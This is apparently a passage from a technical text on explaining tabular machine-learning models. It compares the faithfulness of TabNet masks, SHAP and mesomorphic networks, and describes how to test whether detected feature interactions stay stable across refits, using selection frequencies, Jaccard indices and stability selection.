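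They also removed features in order of attention and retrained the network each time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started with the features that had the most attention. This supports using attention to rank useful features, although retraining does not show which of them the original network used. The comparison with SHAP is less convincing because they applied SHAP to XGBoost, which lost more accuracy on the hard tasks. SHAP may have correctly described a model that had not found the informative features.

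Another test, by Raieli and colleagues, comes closer to checking combinations of columns. They used a version of sTabNet for tables without biological annotations, in which each neuron receives a few columns reached by a random walk between columns with similar values. They put an attention layer over these neurons and found that removing the five columns most associated with the top neuron reduced accuracy more than removing five random columns. But columns with similar values need not interact, and removing them also removes their main effects.

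TabNet's masks did much worse in a benchmark from *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023). The benchmark compared TabNet and several explanation methods with the paper's own mesomorphic network, which generates a separate set of linear coefficients for each row. It used three synthetic tables with uncorrelated features. The faithfulness score below is high when the features with the largest attributions also change the prediction most.

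| Explanation | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| TabNet masks | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mesomorphic network | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The correlation of TabNet's masks with the true Shapley values was similarly low, between 0.07 and 0.13. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because masks, unlike Shapley values, cannot be negative. The masks still carried some information, since they beat random weights on another measure, infidelity, for all three tables. TabNet had identified the relevant columns well in its own synthetic tests, but those tested only which columns matter at all, while the benchmark tests how much each one matters in a given row. Most readers want the latter from an explanation of a single prediction.

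### Refitting the model

The true interactions in a real table are unknown, but the analyst can still retrain the model and check whether the same pairs appear again. It helps to change one thing at a time between runs.

| What the analyst repeats | What stays fixed | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | The model and the rows | The method is noisy, for example because it draws random baselines |
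| Training, with a new random seed | The rows | Networks trained on the same data use different pairs |
| Training, on a random half of the users | The settings | The pairs depend on who is in the sample |

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measure how much an explanation changes when the row changes slightly, another kind of stability that they call robustness. An explanation can be robust in this sense for every trained network and still differ from one network to the next.

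Random halves are a stricter test than five-fold cross-validation, because two of them share about half of their rows instead of three quarters.

After each refit, the analyst saves the top $k$ pairs. A pair's selection frequency is the share of refits in which it appears in the top $k$. In this invented example, five refits on eight fields each return the top four pairs.

| Pair | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 | Refit 5 | Frequency |
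|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device × hour | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1.0 |
| Age × genre | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 0.8 |
| City × language | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | 0.6 |
| Country × language | | ✓ | | ✓ | | 0.4 |
| Device × weather | ✓ | | | ✓ | | 0.4 |
| Age × device | | | ✓ | | ✓ | 0.4 |
| Genre × hour | | ✓ | | | | 0.2 |
| City × hour | | | | | ✓ | 0.2 |

The Jaccard index compares whole lists. Refits 1 and 3 share three of their five distinct pairs, which gives 0.6, while refits 2 and 5 share one of seven, which gives 0.14. The average over all ten comparisons is 0.40.

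That number needs a chance level beside it. Random lists of four from these 28 pairs would average about 0.09. For the 21 field pairs of MovieLens-1M, random top tens already average about 0.3, but for Criteo's 741 field pairs random top twenties average only about 0.01. The same index can therefore mean strong agreement on one table and none on another. (TabOmics's top-100 gene lists, with an index of 0.34 between folds, were far above chance because they came from thousands of genes.)

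Each refit in the example contains exactly one of the two language pairs. City almost determines country, so the pairs are near-duplicates, like the crosses that replaced each other under the lasso. If the analyst treats them as one finding, "language together with city or country", its frequency is 1.0 and the average Jaccard index rises to 0.56. The analyst should choose such groups from the correlations between columns before looking at the lists, because anyone who has seen the lists can always find a grouping that makes the results look stable.

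Five refits are too few to decide about individual pairs, because a frequency of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.22 with five refits, compared with 0.05 with a hundred.

### A threshold for the selection frequency

Stability selection applies a threshold to these frequencies, measured on random half-samples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who introduced it in 2010, also derived a bound on its mistakes. If each half-sample selects $q$ of $p$ candidates on average, and the analyst keeps those with a frequency of at least $\pi$, then

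$$\text{expected number of false terms}\;\le\;\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

With 435 candidate crosses, 20 selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.75, the bound is 1.8 false crosses. With 60 selections it is 16.6, which may be more than the number of crosses that pass the threshold. The lasso penalty should therefore be high enough to select only a few crosses per half-sample.

The bound assumes that the method is equally likely to select any of the false crosses. This assumption fails when features are correlated, because the method is then much more likely to select a near-duplicate of a true cross than an unrelated one. The rule can also discard a real pattern. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 would drop both language pairs, even though every refit used one or the other.

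### How stable TabNet's importances are

Refitting a model can change even the importance of single features. Wa, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, repeatedly trained TabNet on samples from a table of Taiwanese credit card clients and correlated the resulting feature importances. The share of correlations between refits that fell below 0.5 was 56% with 2,333 rows and 24% with 10,000 rows. No correlation exceeded 0.9 at either size.

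They also proposed a modified TabNet with the same name as Si and colleagues' model, InterpreTabNet. The modified TabNet had a higher average stability score at every sample size. On a table of 569 breast cancer biopsies, its AUROC was 0.99, but its stability score was only 0.23. The score counts any correlation from 0 to 0.3 as 0.2, so nearly all the refits must have disagreed about which features matter. The 30 features describe cell nuclei and include their radius, perimeter and area, which almost determine one another, so a model can rely on any of them and predict equally well.

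Wa and colleagues did not measure the stability of feature pairs. Pairs are likely to be less stable than single features, since a pair reappears only if both of its features do.

### Equally accurate models that use different pairs

Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are binary, $x_1$ equals 1 in half the rows, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ agree in 95% of rows. The models $2x_1x_2$ and $2x_1x_3$ give different predictions only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ disagree, which happens in 2.5% of rows, or about five rows in a test set of 200. But the mixed difference of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 2 in the first model and 0 in the second. A faithful explanation must therefore list different pairs for the two models, and a method that gave the same list for both would be more stable but less accurate.

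The choice matters when the data change. Li (2026) proves a general version of this in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. Suppose two models have nearly equal average error, but one is worse by at least $\delta$ in some region of the data. If a share $\lambda$ of new cases comes from that region and the rest from the usual mix, the gap becomes at least $\lambda\delta$ minus the original difference. Here, if $2x_1x_2$ is the true function, the other model's squared error is higher by 4 on average where the two disagree, which makes its average error 0.1 higher on the usual mix of rows. Drawing a tenth of the new cases from the rows where the models disagree would widen that gap to 0.49.

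The Adult census table is a likely example of such substitution, because it records education twice, once as a category and once as a number. In the rankings that Kadra and colleagues published, the category ranked third and the number twelfth for a decision tree, while the number ranked second and the category ninth for the mesomorphic network. The two rankings also used different importance measures, but each model probably relied on one version of the same information.

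Explanations can disagree even when features are uncorrelated. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores as a weighted sum of four independent features and trained five models, all with low error. The average size of the SHAP values for credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across the models, while the true value was 31.25. Two models also reversed the order of the two least important features. This disagreement is mild, since their true values were 24 and 25, and it comes from ordinary estimation error in a table without correlations or interactions.

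Explanations can even differ between models that agree on every prediction. The mesomorphic network's output is $\sum_m w_m(x)\,x_m$ plus a constant, with coefficients that depend on the row. For the function $x_1x_2$ and the row (2, 3), the coefficients (3, 0) and (0, 2) both give 6, but the first pair credits the whole prediction to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$. Training includes a lasso penalty on the coefficients, which favours (0, 2) because 2 is smaller than 3, so the credit would go to the feature with the larger value. The mixed difference is the same for both models.

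An analyst who finds disagreement between refits should compute mixed differences in each network. If the mixed differences also disagree, the networks use different pairs, and the report should list the alternative pairs. An explanation of one deployed network can still be correct, but the report should not present it as a finding about the data. If the mixed differences agree and only the attention maps change, the maps are unstable but the interactions the networks use are not.

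### Stable explanations that are wrong

Perfect stability is easy to achieve, since a program that always listed the first ten pairs in alphabetical order would have a Jaccard index of 1. Real methods can be consistent for equally bad reasons. A search that requires main effects will omit the pair $s$ and $t$ from the planted table in nearly every refit, and a lasso that never receives the phone column will select the copy every time.

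On the second causal table of Dubbeldam and colleagues, FT-Transformer's recovery AUROC, averaged over many seeds, was between 0.37 and 0.39 at all four sample sizes. Its maps were consistently worse than chance as a guide to the true graph, and comparing refits would not have revealed this.

To catch a mistake that the explanation method repeats across refits, the analyst can measure each pair's mixed difference in the network from the same refit, compare it with that of random pairs, and add it to the table of selection frequencies. If a pair appears on 95 of 100 lists but its mixed difference is no larger than a random pair's, its frequent selection reflects the explanation method rather than the networks.
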